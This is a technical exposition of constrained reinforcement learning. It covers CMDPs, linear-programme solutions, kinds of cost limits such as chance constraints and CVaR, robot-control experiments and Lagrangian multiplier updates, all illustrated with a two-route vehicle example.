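# Reinforcement learning under a budget of constraint violations, with applications to continuous control

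## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns to act from the results of its own actions. A designer supplies a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In robotics and driving, there is usually a second requirement that the machine seldom collide or strain its joints. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists such safety constraints among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation.

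Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety separately from reward. Unsafe behaviour incurs a cost at each step, and the designer sets a budget $d$ that limits the total cost. If each violation of a safety rule has a cost of 1, the budget is the number of violations allowed.

At each time step, the controller observes a state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action, such as the torque on each motor. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with some randomness, which makes this a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A run is one episode, from a starting state to the end. Its discounted return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards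 count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and a first action, under a particular policy. A critic is a learned estimate of a value function, often a neural network, and many algorithms for continuous control use its gradients to improve the policy.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function $c(s,a)$ beside the reward function $r(s,a)$, and with a budget $d$. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

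$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes an average over the starting state, chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy. A policy that satisfies the inequality is called feasible. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, and other formulations limit the cost in bad cases or in every run instead of the average. Discounting applies to both the cost and the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the total instead of 1, so a discounted budget is not a plain count of violations.

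For example, suppose a vehicle chooses between two routes once per run, with a cost budget of 1. The fast route gives a reward of 10, and its cost is 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is 4. The slow route gives a reward of 4 and has a cost of 0.

Suppose the vehicle takes the fast route with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$, and its expected cost is $4p$. The budget is 1, so $4p \le 1$ and $p$ can be at most 0.25. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy takes the fast route 25% of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5. In a thousand runs, about 250 would use the fast route and about 100 of those would incur the cost of 10, which averages to 1 per run. A vehicle that must always make the same choice can only take the slow route, for a reward of 4, which is 1.5 less than the best policy's expected reward.

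An ordinary MDP doesn't need this kind of randomness, because some deterministic policy is always optimal, and optimal from every starting state at once. A budget can also make the best policy depend on where runs start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the mathematics of CMDPs, gives an example with two states, left and right, and a second signal that must average at least 0. In the left state, the controller can stay, which yields 0 on both the reward and the second signal, or move right, which yields reward 1 but −1 on the second signal. In the right state, it can only stay, which yields 1 on both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. If every run starts on the left, the only feasible policy never moves. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their surplus on the second signal offsets some moves from the left, and the best policy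 moves from the left state a third of the time. If half of them start on the right, it always moves. The best action on the left therefore depends on the share of runs that start on the right, and a policy that just keeps within its limit under one mix of starting states can break it under another.

### Why a weighted sum is not enough

A simpler design would train an ordinary controller on $r - wc$, the reward minus the cost times a weight $w$. Carrara, Leurent and colleagues argue against this in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), using the example of a car that must balance speed against crashes. For a fixed $w$, the best attainable score is a single number. The pairs of expected speed and expected crashes that give this score lie on a straight line, and the manufacturer cannot control where on the line the trained policy will fall, so the policy may make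 up for many crashes with high speed.

In the two-route example the fast route scores $10 - 4w$ on average and the slow route scores 4:

| Share of runs on the fast route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Score at $w=1$ | Score at $w=1.5$ | Score at $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The vehicle should always take the fast route, at an expected cost of 4, if the weight is below 1.5, and never take it if the weight is above 1.5. As the weight rises past 1.5, the expected cost therefore jumps from 4 to 0. At exactly 1.5 every mixture has the same score, so no weight makes taking the fast route 25% of the time, which gives the permitted expected cost of 1, the only optimal policy.

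This is the worst case for weighted sums. In some continuous problems the best trade-off between reward and cost is a smooth curve, and each point on the curve has a weight that selects it, so a designer could find the right weight by trial and error. But Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the right weight depends on how the environment behaves, which the designer usually does not know. Suppose the vehicle's designer has chosen $w = 1.8$, which selects the slow route, and road repairs then lower the chance of the cost from 0.4 to 0.3. The fast route now scores $10 - 1.8 \times 3 = 4.6$, so the vehicle always takes it, and the expected cost rises from 0 to 3 even though the road is safer. Under a budget of 1, the same repairs would let the vehicle use the fast route at most a third of the time.

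Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also give an example in which the failure extends over time. A robot moves among a centre and two outer places. From the centre it must go to one of the outer places, and from an outer place it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outer place and as much of the rest as possible at the centre. It can do this by choosing each permitted move with probability one half. Suppose instead that the robot maximizes a reward of 1 for each visit to the centre and a fixed weight for each visit to an outer place. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by spending half its time at the centre, which leaves too little for the outer places. If the larger weight exceeds 1, the robot should stay at that place forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, including one that never leaves the first outer place it reaches.

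*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that, for a class of problems that includes CMDPs, a fixed reward for each state and action cannot always express the goal. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers get around this by changing the weight on cost during training.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

When the states and actions are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known, a CMDP has an exact solution. It rests on a change of variables. Instead of the policy's probabilities, the unknowns are the numbers of times the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the table

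$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

the expected number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$, with later visits discounted. (Many authors multiply it by $1-\gamma$, so that the entries sum to 1.) The expected return is then $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $\rho$. Neither is linear in the policy, whose probabilities multiply one another along a run.

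Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ for the probability of reaching $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. Every occupancy measure satisfies these balance equations, and every non-negative table that satisfies them belongs to some policy. The CMDP therefore becomes

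$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\rho\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \rho(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d .\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear programme because the objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For the two routes, the table has two entries, $x$ for fast and $y$ for slow, and no discounting is needed because each run contains one decision. The programme maximises $10x + 4y$ subject to $x + y = 1$ and $4x \le 1$, and its solution is $x = 0.25$ and $y = 0.75$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives a version for runs of a fixed length, with a separate table for each time step.

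Dividing the solution $\rho$ by its sum over actions gives a policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. The choice of action is arbitrary in states that the solution never visits, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. The same formula proves that a controller in a CMDP needs no memory. Applying it to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that depends on past states and actions, gives a policy that depends only on the current state. The new policy has the same occupancy measure and hence the same expected reward and cost.

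An optimal policy also needs little randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, the controller therefore needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

Engineers may still want a policy with no randomness, since it is hard to account for a vehicle that chooses its actions at random. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does so efficiently in every case. The proof turns a network of $N$ points into a CMDP in which the points are states, the links are actions, and each departure from one chosen point earns 1. Two constraints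 together force the discounted total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy achieves that total only if it returns to the chosen point after exactly $N$ steps, visiting every other point once along the way, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

### Continuous states and actions

The linear programme has one unknown per state-action pair and one equation per state, and it requires known transition probabilities. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen state coordinates, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with ten values per coordinate would have $10^{14}$ states, and the transition probabilities would be unknown.

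The theory extends to continuous spaces better than the computation does. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) replace the table with a measure over regions of states and actions, and the sums with integrals. They prove that, under conditions on continuity and the growth of rewards, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With one constraint, this policy can mix two deterministic policies in proportions that may vary from state to state.

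They also show, under slightly stronger conditions, that a deterministic optimal policy exists if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. The policy can then use randomness in the state instead of choosing actions at random. If each run of the two-route task began with a continuous sensor reading unrelated to the danger, the vehicle could take the fast route whenever the reading fell in the lowest quarter of its distribution, and again earn 5.5 at an expected cost of 1.

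These proofs show that a solution exists, but the linear programme behind them has infinitely many unknowns. For ordinary MDPs, the usual remedy is to replace the state space with a finite grid or sample and apply approximate dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that this method does not carry over to constrained problems. The difficulty is that the best continuation from a state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses elsewhere, which the state does not record. As late as 2020, Chow, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* that there were few results for CMDPs with unknown models or with large or infinite spaces.

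Most algorithms for continuous control therefore do not use the table. They represent the policy by a neural network, estimate its expected reward and cost from sampled runs, and adjust the network's parameters step by step. Many train a cost critic, a learned estimate of the cost still to come, alongside the critic for reward. Whether the policy stays within its budget then depends on how accurate that estimate is. If a cost critic put the expected cost of the fast route at 2 instead of 4, the vehicle would take that route half the time, for an estimated cost equal to its budget of 1 but a true expected cost of 2.

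## What a budget can limit: averages, bad cases, every run, or utility

The vehicle that takes the fast route in 25% of its runs stays within its budget of 1 only on average, because one run in ten has a cost of 10. This is fine if the operator meant the budget as an average, but not if the operator meant it as a limit on every run.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven ways to formulate safety constraints. Their list of representative algorithms includes more than twenty works on expected total cost and only two on the total cost of every run, so most available methods limit the average cost.

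Let $C=\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of one run. This cost varies from run to run, and each kind of budget limits a different feature of its distribution.

### Five limits on cost

A CMDP limits the mean cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$. For the two routes, this condition is $4p\le 1$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the fast route, and it gives an expected reward of 5.5.

A chance constraint limits the share of runs that go over the budget:

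$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C>d)\le\delta .$$

On the two routes, a run costs more than 1 with probability $0.4p$. If at most 5% of runs may do so, $p$ can be at most 0.125, and the highest expected reward is $4 + 6 \times 0.125 = 4.75$. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) relate this limit to the value at risk, a quantity from finance, in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. The value at risk at confidence level $\alpha$ is the smallest number $z$ such that $C \le z$ with probability at least $\alpha$. The chance constraint is equivalent to requiring that the value at risk at level $1-\delta$ be at most $d$. In robotics, the robot must often stay inside a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is the same limit with a cost of 1 for each step outside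 the set and a budget of 0.

A chance constraint does not depend on how far a run goes over the budget. If an accident on the fast route cost 1,000 instead of 10, the vehicle could still take that route in 12.5% of its runs. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the cost into account. It is the mean cost of the worst share of runs, and Chow and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

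where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The confidence level $\alpha = 0.9$ corresponds to the worst 10% of runs. When accidents make up less than 10% of all runs, the worst tenth contains every accident and enough free runs to fill it up, so its mean cost is $10 \times 0.4p / 0.1 = 40p$. A limit of 1 gives $p = 0.025$ and an expected reward of 4.15.

Value at risk and CVaR can differ greatly. Under the 25% policy, exactly 90% of runs have a cost of 0, so the value at risk at level 0.9 is 0. The other 10% all have a cost of 10, so the CVaR at the same level is 10.

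An almost-sure constraint requires $\Pr_\pi(C\le d)=1$. Any positive $p$ produces some runs with $C=10$, so the vehicle must always take the slow route, which gives a reward of 4.

The last limit applies to each step instead of the total, requiring $c(s_t,a_t)\le \bar c$ at every step of every run with probability 1. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, also let the cost depend on the next state. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a transition that breaks the limit, and a state unsafe if every action there is unsafe. An action may stay within the limit now and still lead to an unsafe state, so the controller has to look ahead. Each run of the two-route task contains one decision, so a limit of 1 per step again leaves only the slow route.

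| Limit | Runs on the fast route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Runs that cost 10 | Chance of 20 runs in a row without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 25% | 5.5 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 1 | 12.5% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 5% | 36% |
| Worst 10% of runs cost at most 1 on average | 2.5% | 4.15 | 0.1 | 1% | 82% |
| Every run costs at most 1 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
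| Every step costs at most 1 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In a problem this small, every limit is a cap on $p$, so an expected-cost budget of 0.1 would reproduce the third row. But this match depends on the distribution of costs. Suppose accidents on the fast route were half as frequent but had twice the cost, giving a cost of 20 with probability 0.2. The expected cost would still be $4p$ and the mean of the worst tenth would still be $40p$, so those two limits would permit the same policies as before. The chance constraint would now permit the fast route in 25% of runs instead of 12.5%.

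The first three limits also treat the vehicle's choice of route as random. The policies in the table satisfy their limits by rarely taking the fast route, without making it any safer. A passenger who learns that today's run will use that route still faces a 40% chance of an accident under any of the three limits.

### Which limits imply which

Suppose costs are never negative, there is no discounting, and each limit on the total cost has the same budget $d$. If every run stays within $d$, so do the mean and the CVaR at any level. A limit on the CVaR implies the same limit on the mean, because the worst $1-\alpha$ of runs have at least as high a mean cost as all runs together. It also caps the share of runs over budget, but only at $1-\alpha$. For example, a controller with a total cost of 1.1 in 9% of its runs and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 0.99 in its worst tenth. It meets a CVaR limit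 of 1 at $\alpha = 0.9$, but would fail a 5% limit on the share of runs whose cost exceeds 1.

A policy can satisfy the limit on the mean without satisfying the chance constraint, and vice versa. The 25% policy meets the limit on the mean but violates the chance constraint. A controller with a cost of 1 in 95% of its runs and 10 in the other 5% satisfies the chance constraint, but its mean cost of 1.45 is over the limit.

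A designer can still enforce a chance constraint by setting a smaller expected-cost budget. Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(C>d)\le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$, so an expected cost of at most 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of runs cost more than 1. In the two-route example, this means $4p \le 0.05$, or $p = 0.0125$ at the limit, for a reward of 4.075. The vehicle then makes only a tenth of the fast trips that the chance constraint allows. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar method for keeping a robot out of a set of unsafe states. The probability of ever entering the set is at most the expected number of steps spent there, which is an ordinary expected cost. The bound is loose when unsafe steps come in clusters, since a single visit to a ditch that lasts ten steps is counted ten times. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* also notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply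 the probabilistic constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

If the total cost of a run stays within $d$, so does the cost of every step, but the converse is false. If the cost of 10 on the fast route consisted of ten scrapes with a cost of 1 each, a limit of 1 per step would let the vehicle take that route every time, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4. A fixed limit per step can enforce a limit on the total only if the step limit is small, such as $d/H$ for a run of $H$ steps, but this also rules out runs that stay within $d$ with one high-cost step and many zero-cost steps.

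Wachi and colleagues show that a limit that changes at each step removes this mismatch. A run stays within its budget exactly when the cost of each step is no more than the remaining budget, which algorithms for almost-sure constraints track. The survey extends the argument to expected cost by using the mean remaining budget as the limit at each step. This version is less useful in practice because the mean depends on the policy, so the designer cannot calculate it before choosing one.

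### Memory and the spread between runs

A controller that only has to meet a limit on expected cost needs no memory of earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example that it can need memory when the limit applies to every run. The controller repeatedly chooses left or right. Left yields a reward of 1 and one unit of damage, and right ends the run. With an almost-sure budget of 5, the best controller goes left five times and then right. A controller without memory cannot track how many times it has gone left, so if it has any chance of going left, it will sometimes do so six times or more. Its only safe policy is to go right at once and earn nothing.

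Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, a controller without memory can choose left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns 5 on average, the same as the controller that counts. Castellano and colleagues plotted the damage per run and found that it was always 5 for the controller that counts but varied widely for the one without memory. The probability of 5/6 implies that a sixth of the memoryless controller's runs end with no damage and about a third end with more than 5.

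The stricter limit does not lower the achievable reward here, although it did in the example of the two routes. The controller that keeps count satisfies both limits and is optimal even under the limit on expected damage. The problem with this average limit is that it does not lead an algorithm to choose the regular controller over the erratic one.

### A floor on expected utility

Some requirements are easier to state as a minimum. A walking robot should keep up a certain speed, and a wireless network should deliver a certain share of its packets. A utility constraint adds a second signal $u(s,a)$ besides the reward and requires its expected total to reach a level $b$:

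$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ge b .$$

Ding, Zhang and colleagues state their problem in this form in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Setting $c=-u$ and $d=-b$ turns the floor on expected utility into a budget for expected cost, so all the theory of CMDPs with expected costs applies. In the example with two routes, let the utility be 1 for a run without an accident and 0 otherwise. A floor of 0.9 on expected utility then requires $1-0.4p\ge 0.9$, which again gives $p=0.25$ as the largest allowed value.

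Many algorithms and proofs assume that costs are never negative, which $-u$ usually violates. If the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, the designer can use $c=1-u$ instead. A floor of $b$ on utility then becomes a budget of $H-b$ for undiscounted runs of $H$ steps, or $1/(1-\gamma)-b$ for infinite discounted runs. This only works if the policy cannot change the length of a run. Suppose a robot earns a utility of 1 for each step it stays upright, a run lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls, and the floor is 900. A robot that falls at once ends far below the floor, but its cost is at most 1, well within the corresponding budget of 100.

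Allowing the utility to be positive at some steps and negative at others makes a larger difference. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out that when costs are never negative, keeping the total within the budget is the same as keeping every partial sum within it. A run that has exceeded the budget cannot recover. If the utility can take either sign, the run can recover, and an early surplus can also offset a later shortfall.

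The two routes illustrate this if each run scores 1 minus its cost and the average score over many runs must be at least 0. A run without an accident scores 1, and a run with one scores −9. After nine accident-free runs the vehicle has a surplus of 9, and an accident on the tenth brings the total to 0. If the accident comes first, the total falls to −9 and takes nine accident-free runs to return to 0. Both sequences average 0 over the ten runs, so a floor on the average does not distinguish them.

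Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study constraints of this kind. Their constraint signal lies between −1 and 1 and must average at least 0 in the long run. Their algorithm keeps a running total of the signal, in which surplus offsets violation. One application they mention is minimizing wireless transmission power while keeping average delay under a limit. Offsetting makes sense there, because quick packets make up for slow ones when the user cares about average delay. It makes less sense for collisions, because careful driving at other times does not undo a crash.

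Discounting gives early surpluses more weight than later shortfalls. With $\gamma=0.99$, a controller that scores 1 on each of its first 69 steps and −1 on every later step has a discounted total slightly above 0, although its long-run average is −1. This is an extreme example of a problem Yu and colleagues mention, where a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average.

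### Nonlinear utility

In economics and risk theory, "utility" often means something else, a curved function that makes a large loss count for more than several small ones of the same total size. A constraint can apply such a function to the total cost of a run. Chow and colleagues trace an exponential version to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972, and note that its parameter is often hard to choose. The entropic risk measure is the same idea with a logarithm that converts the result back into units of cost:

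$$\rho_\beta(C)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

The entropic risk is close to the mean cost when $\beta$ is small and approaches the cost of the worst possible run as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 25% policy scores $2\log(0.9+0.1e^{5})\approx 5.51$, far above the budget of 1. To meet the budget, the vehicle must cut its fast trips to about 1.1% of runs, which gives a reward of 4.07. With $\beta=0.1$, the same budget allows fast trips on 15% of runs and gives a reward of 4.92. The choice of $\beta$ therefore matters at least as much as the size of the budget, and few operators would have a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1.

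In return, the measure tightly limits how often very large costs occur. If $\rho_\beta(C)\le d$, the share of runs that cost $x$ or more is at most $e^{-\beta(x-d)}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and a budget of 1, at most 1.1% of runs can cost 10 or more, and at most about 0.0075% can cost 20 or more, for any controller and any distribution of costs. The measure therefore also sharply restricts behavior that risks rare disasters. If accidents on the fast route became half as frequent but cost twice as much, the permitted share of fast trips would fall from 1.1% to about 0.015%.

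A nonlinear function can instead apply to the occupancy measure, the table of expected visits to each state and action. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues study objectives that are concave functions of this measure in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020). Such functions can express goals about the pattern of behaviour, such as visiting many different states or imitating an expert's habits. For example, an inspection vehicle might have to cover both routes. If $x$ is the share of fast trips, the requirement $x(1-x)\ge 0.09$ keeps $x$ between 10% and 90%. No fixed reward per trip can express this, because the value of one more fast trip depends on how many the vehicle already makes.

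But a function of the occupancy measure, even a nonlinear one, cannot limit bad runs. In the left-right problem of Castellano and colleagues, the counting controller goes left five times and right once. The random controller does the same on average, so the two have the same undiscounted occupancy measure, and any function of it has the same value for both. The entropic measure and the CVaR can distinguish the two controllers because both measures depend on the total cost of each run. A method for "general utilities" may therefore offer no protection against rare high-cost runs.

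### A floor on task performance in robot control

A controller trained only on task reward tends to switch its motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. Designers usually add a penalty on effort and search for a suitable weight. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) instead minimised effort subject to a utility constraint, which set a floor on the expected return from the task, and let the algorithm adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training.

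Bohez and colleagues first compared three ways of training on simulated benchmarks: with the floor, with the task reward alone, and with the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort. In a task where a humanoid figure has to stand up, average task reward was about the same with the floor (0.96) as with the original reward (0.95), but the floor cut the effort penalty from 27.5 to 5.6. In a walking task, the floor cut the effort penalty from 29.6 to 21.6, but task reward also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.87. They expected this drop because a walking figure can always save effort by slowing down until it reaches the floor, which leaves the designer with little more than the specified level of performance.

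The main experiment simulated the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground. The floor applied to forward speed, and the penalty was the power used by the motors plus a charge for collisions between the legs and the body. The alternative used a fixed weight on the penalty and gave no credit for speed beyond the target. The results below are averages over four training runs with a target of 0.5 metres per second.

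| Training method | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Average penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Floor on speed | +0.05 | 143 |

With the largest weight, the robot stood still. With the others, it went faster than necessary and used more power than the robot trained with a floor. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, however, the weight of 0.001 gave a lower penalty than the floor (104 against 127) and missed the target by only 0.01 metres per second. The four weights were also about a factor of three apart, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap, though the floor made such a search unnecessary.

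Bohez and colleagues also compared a floor on the average, which uses a single multiplier, with a floor on the expected return from each state the robot visits, which uses a separate multiplier for each state. Training with a single multiplier swung between policies that were too slow and too fast before it settled. The robot tracked the target more closely and used slightly less power when trained with separate multipliers. The per-state floor is still a limit on an expectation, so it does not guarantee the speed at any particular step.

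Finally, they trained a real robot arm to reach target positions around obstacles while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera. The floor required the cube to be visible 95% of the time. The arm met this requirement after about 200 training steps and learned to reach the targets by about 2,500, following the edge of an obstacle and turning its wrist to keep the cube in view. A run lasted 600 steps at 20 per second, so a 95% average allows 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, with the cube out of view. That is harmless for a camera tag but could be too long if the camera were watching for a person's hand.

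### Average or stricter limits

The strongest practical argument for limiting the average is that expected cost, like expected reward, is an expected sum over steps. The expected total of $r-\lambda c$ is therefore the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost, so an algorithm can handle the constraint with ordinary reinforcement learning, including its critics. Chance constraints lack this structure. Wachi and colleagues report that most work on keeping a robot out of unsafe states with high probability relies on approximations or strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. For CVaR, Chow and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state and optimise the variable $\nu$ along with the policy, and they show convergence only to locally optimal policies.

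Average limits also usually allow more reward, as the two-route table shows, and they remain usable when no policy is perfectly safe. If the slow route had a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 10, the expected-cost solution would hardly change, but no policy could satisfy the almost-sure constraint. This matters in continuous control, where engineers often model disturbances with unbounded distributions. Shi and colleagues face the same difficulty, because no algorithm can avoid unsafe states if every state can eventually be reached from every other. They therefore choose a model that doesn't require every state to be reachable in this way. They also assume that the learner knows in advance which states can follow each action and starts with at least one safe way to complete a run, since otherwise it could not be sure of avoiding unsafe actions in its first run.

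The argument for stricter limits is that good runs cannot make up for some failures. Shi and colleagues cite a blackout in a power grid and a single bad action that damages a robot. Sootla and colleagues argue that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough, and that a car that keeps to its lane only on average can cause a catastrophe. Averaging over runs also makes sense only if the runs continue. If an accident on the fast route destroys the vehicle, there are no savings from later runs, and the 25% policy has a 12% chance of completing twenty runs.

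Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a good run can make up for a bad one. It usually can for energy or wear, since the same operator pays for every run and cares about the total, but it usually can't for injuries. A designer may have to limit both kinds of harm in one robot and can limit them differently. For example, a factory arm could have an expected budget for energy and a limit at every step on the force it applies near people.

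## Turning the constraint into a penalty: Lagrangian methods

When the constraint is a limit on expected cost, an algorithm can train on reward minus weighted cost, but the designer rarely knows the right weight in advance. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, raising it while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below the limit.

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

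Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a run and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost. The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a charge for exceeding it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Each unit of cost over the budget $d$ lowers the objective $L$ by the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and each unit under the budget raises it by $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$.

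The dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian for a given multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. It is never below the best reward attainable within the budget, because a feasible policy's Lagrangian value is never less than its reward. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. The duality gap is the amount, possibly zero, by which the lowest bound exceeds the constrained optimum.

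For the two routes and a budget of 1, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda)=4+6p-\lambda(4p-1)=4+\lambda+(6-4\lambda)\,p .$$

| $\lambda$ | Best share of runs on the fast route | Expected cost | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 100% | 4 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | any | 0 to 4 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 6 |

The dual function reaches its minimum of 5.5 at $\lambda = 1.5$, where both routes have the same penalized reward. That minimum equals the best reward within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

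The slope of $D$ is $d-J_c$ for the policy that maximises the score: −3 when the vehicle always drives fast and +1 when it always drives slowly. An algorithm can therefore move towards the minimum by measuring cost alone. Each round has three steps:

1. Hold $\lambda_k$ fixed and train a policy $\pi_k$ on the reward $r-\lambda_k c$.
2. Run $\pi_k$ and estimate its expected cost, $\hat J_c(\pi_k)$.
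3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+$.

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $[x]_+$ replaces a negative $x$ with 0. Training a policy to completion in every round takes a lot of computation, so most primal-dual methods take only one or a few gradient steps on the policy before updating $\lambda$.

### Why training oscillates

Suppose the vehicle starts at $\lambda=0$ with $\eta=0.2$, finds the best policy in every round and measures its cost exactly. The multiplier goes through 0, 0.6 and 1.2, then repeats the cycle 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 2.0 forever. The vehicle drives fast whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.5, which happens in one of the four rounds in each cycle. Over a cycle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 5.5, exactly the constrained optimum.

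No single policy in the sequence achieves this. If training stops at $\lambda=1.4$, the final policy always takes the fast route, and its expected cost is four times the budget. If training stops in one of the other three rounds, the final policy always takes the slow route and gives up 1.5 of reward. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 1.5, but the policy still switches between always taking the fast route and always taking the slow one.

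The average meets the budget in the long run because the multiplier accumulates any excess. Each unit over the budget raises $\lambda$ by $\eta$, and each unit under it lowers $\lambda$ by at most $\eta$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the average excess after $K$ rounds is therefore at most $\lambda_K/(\eta K)$. In the example $\lambda$ never exceeds 2, so the average excess is at most $10/K$, or 0.01 after 1,000 rounds.

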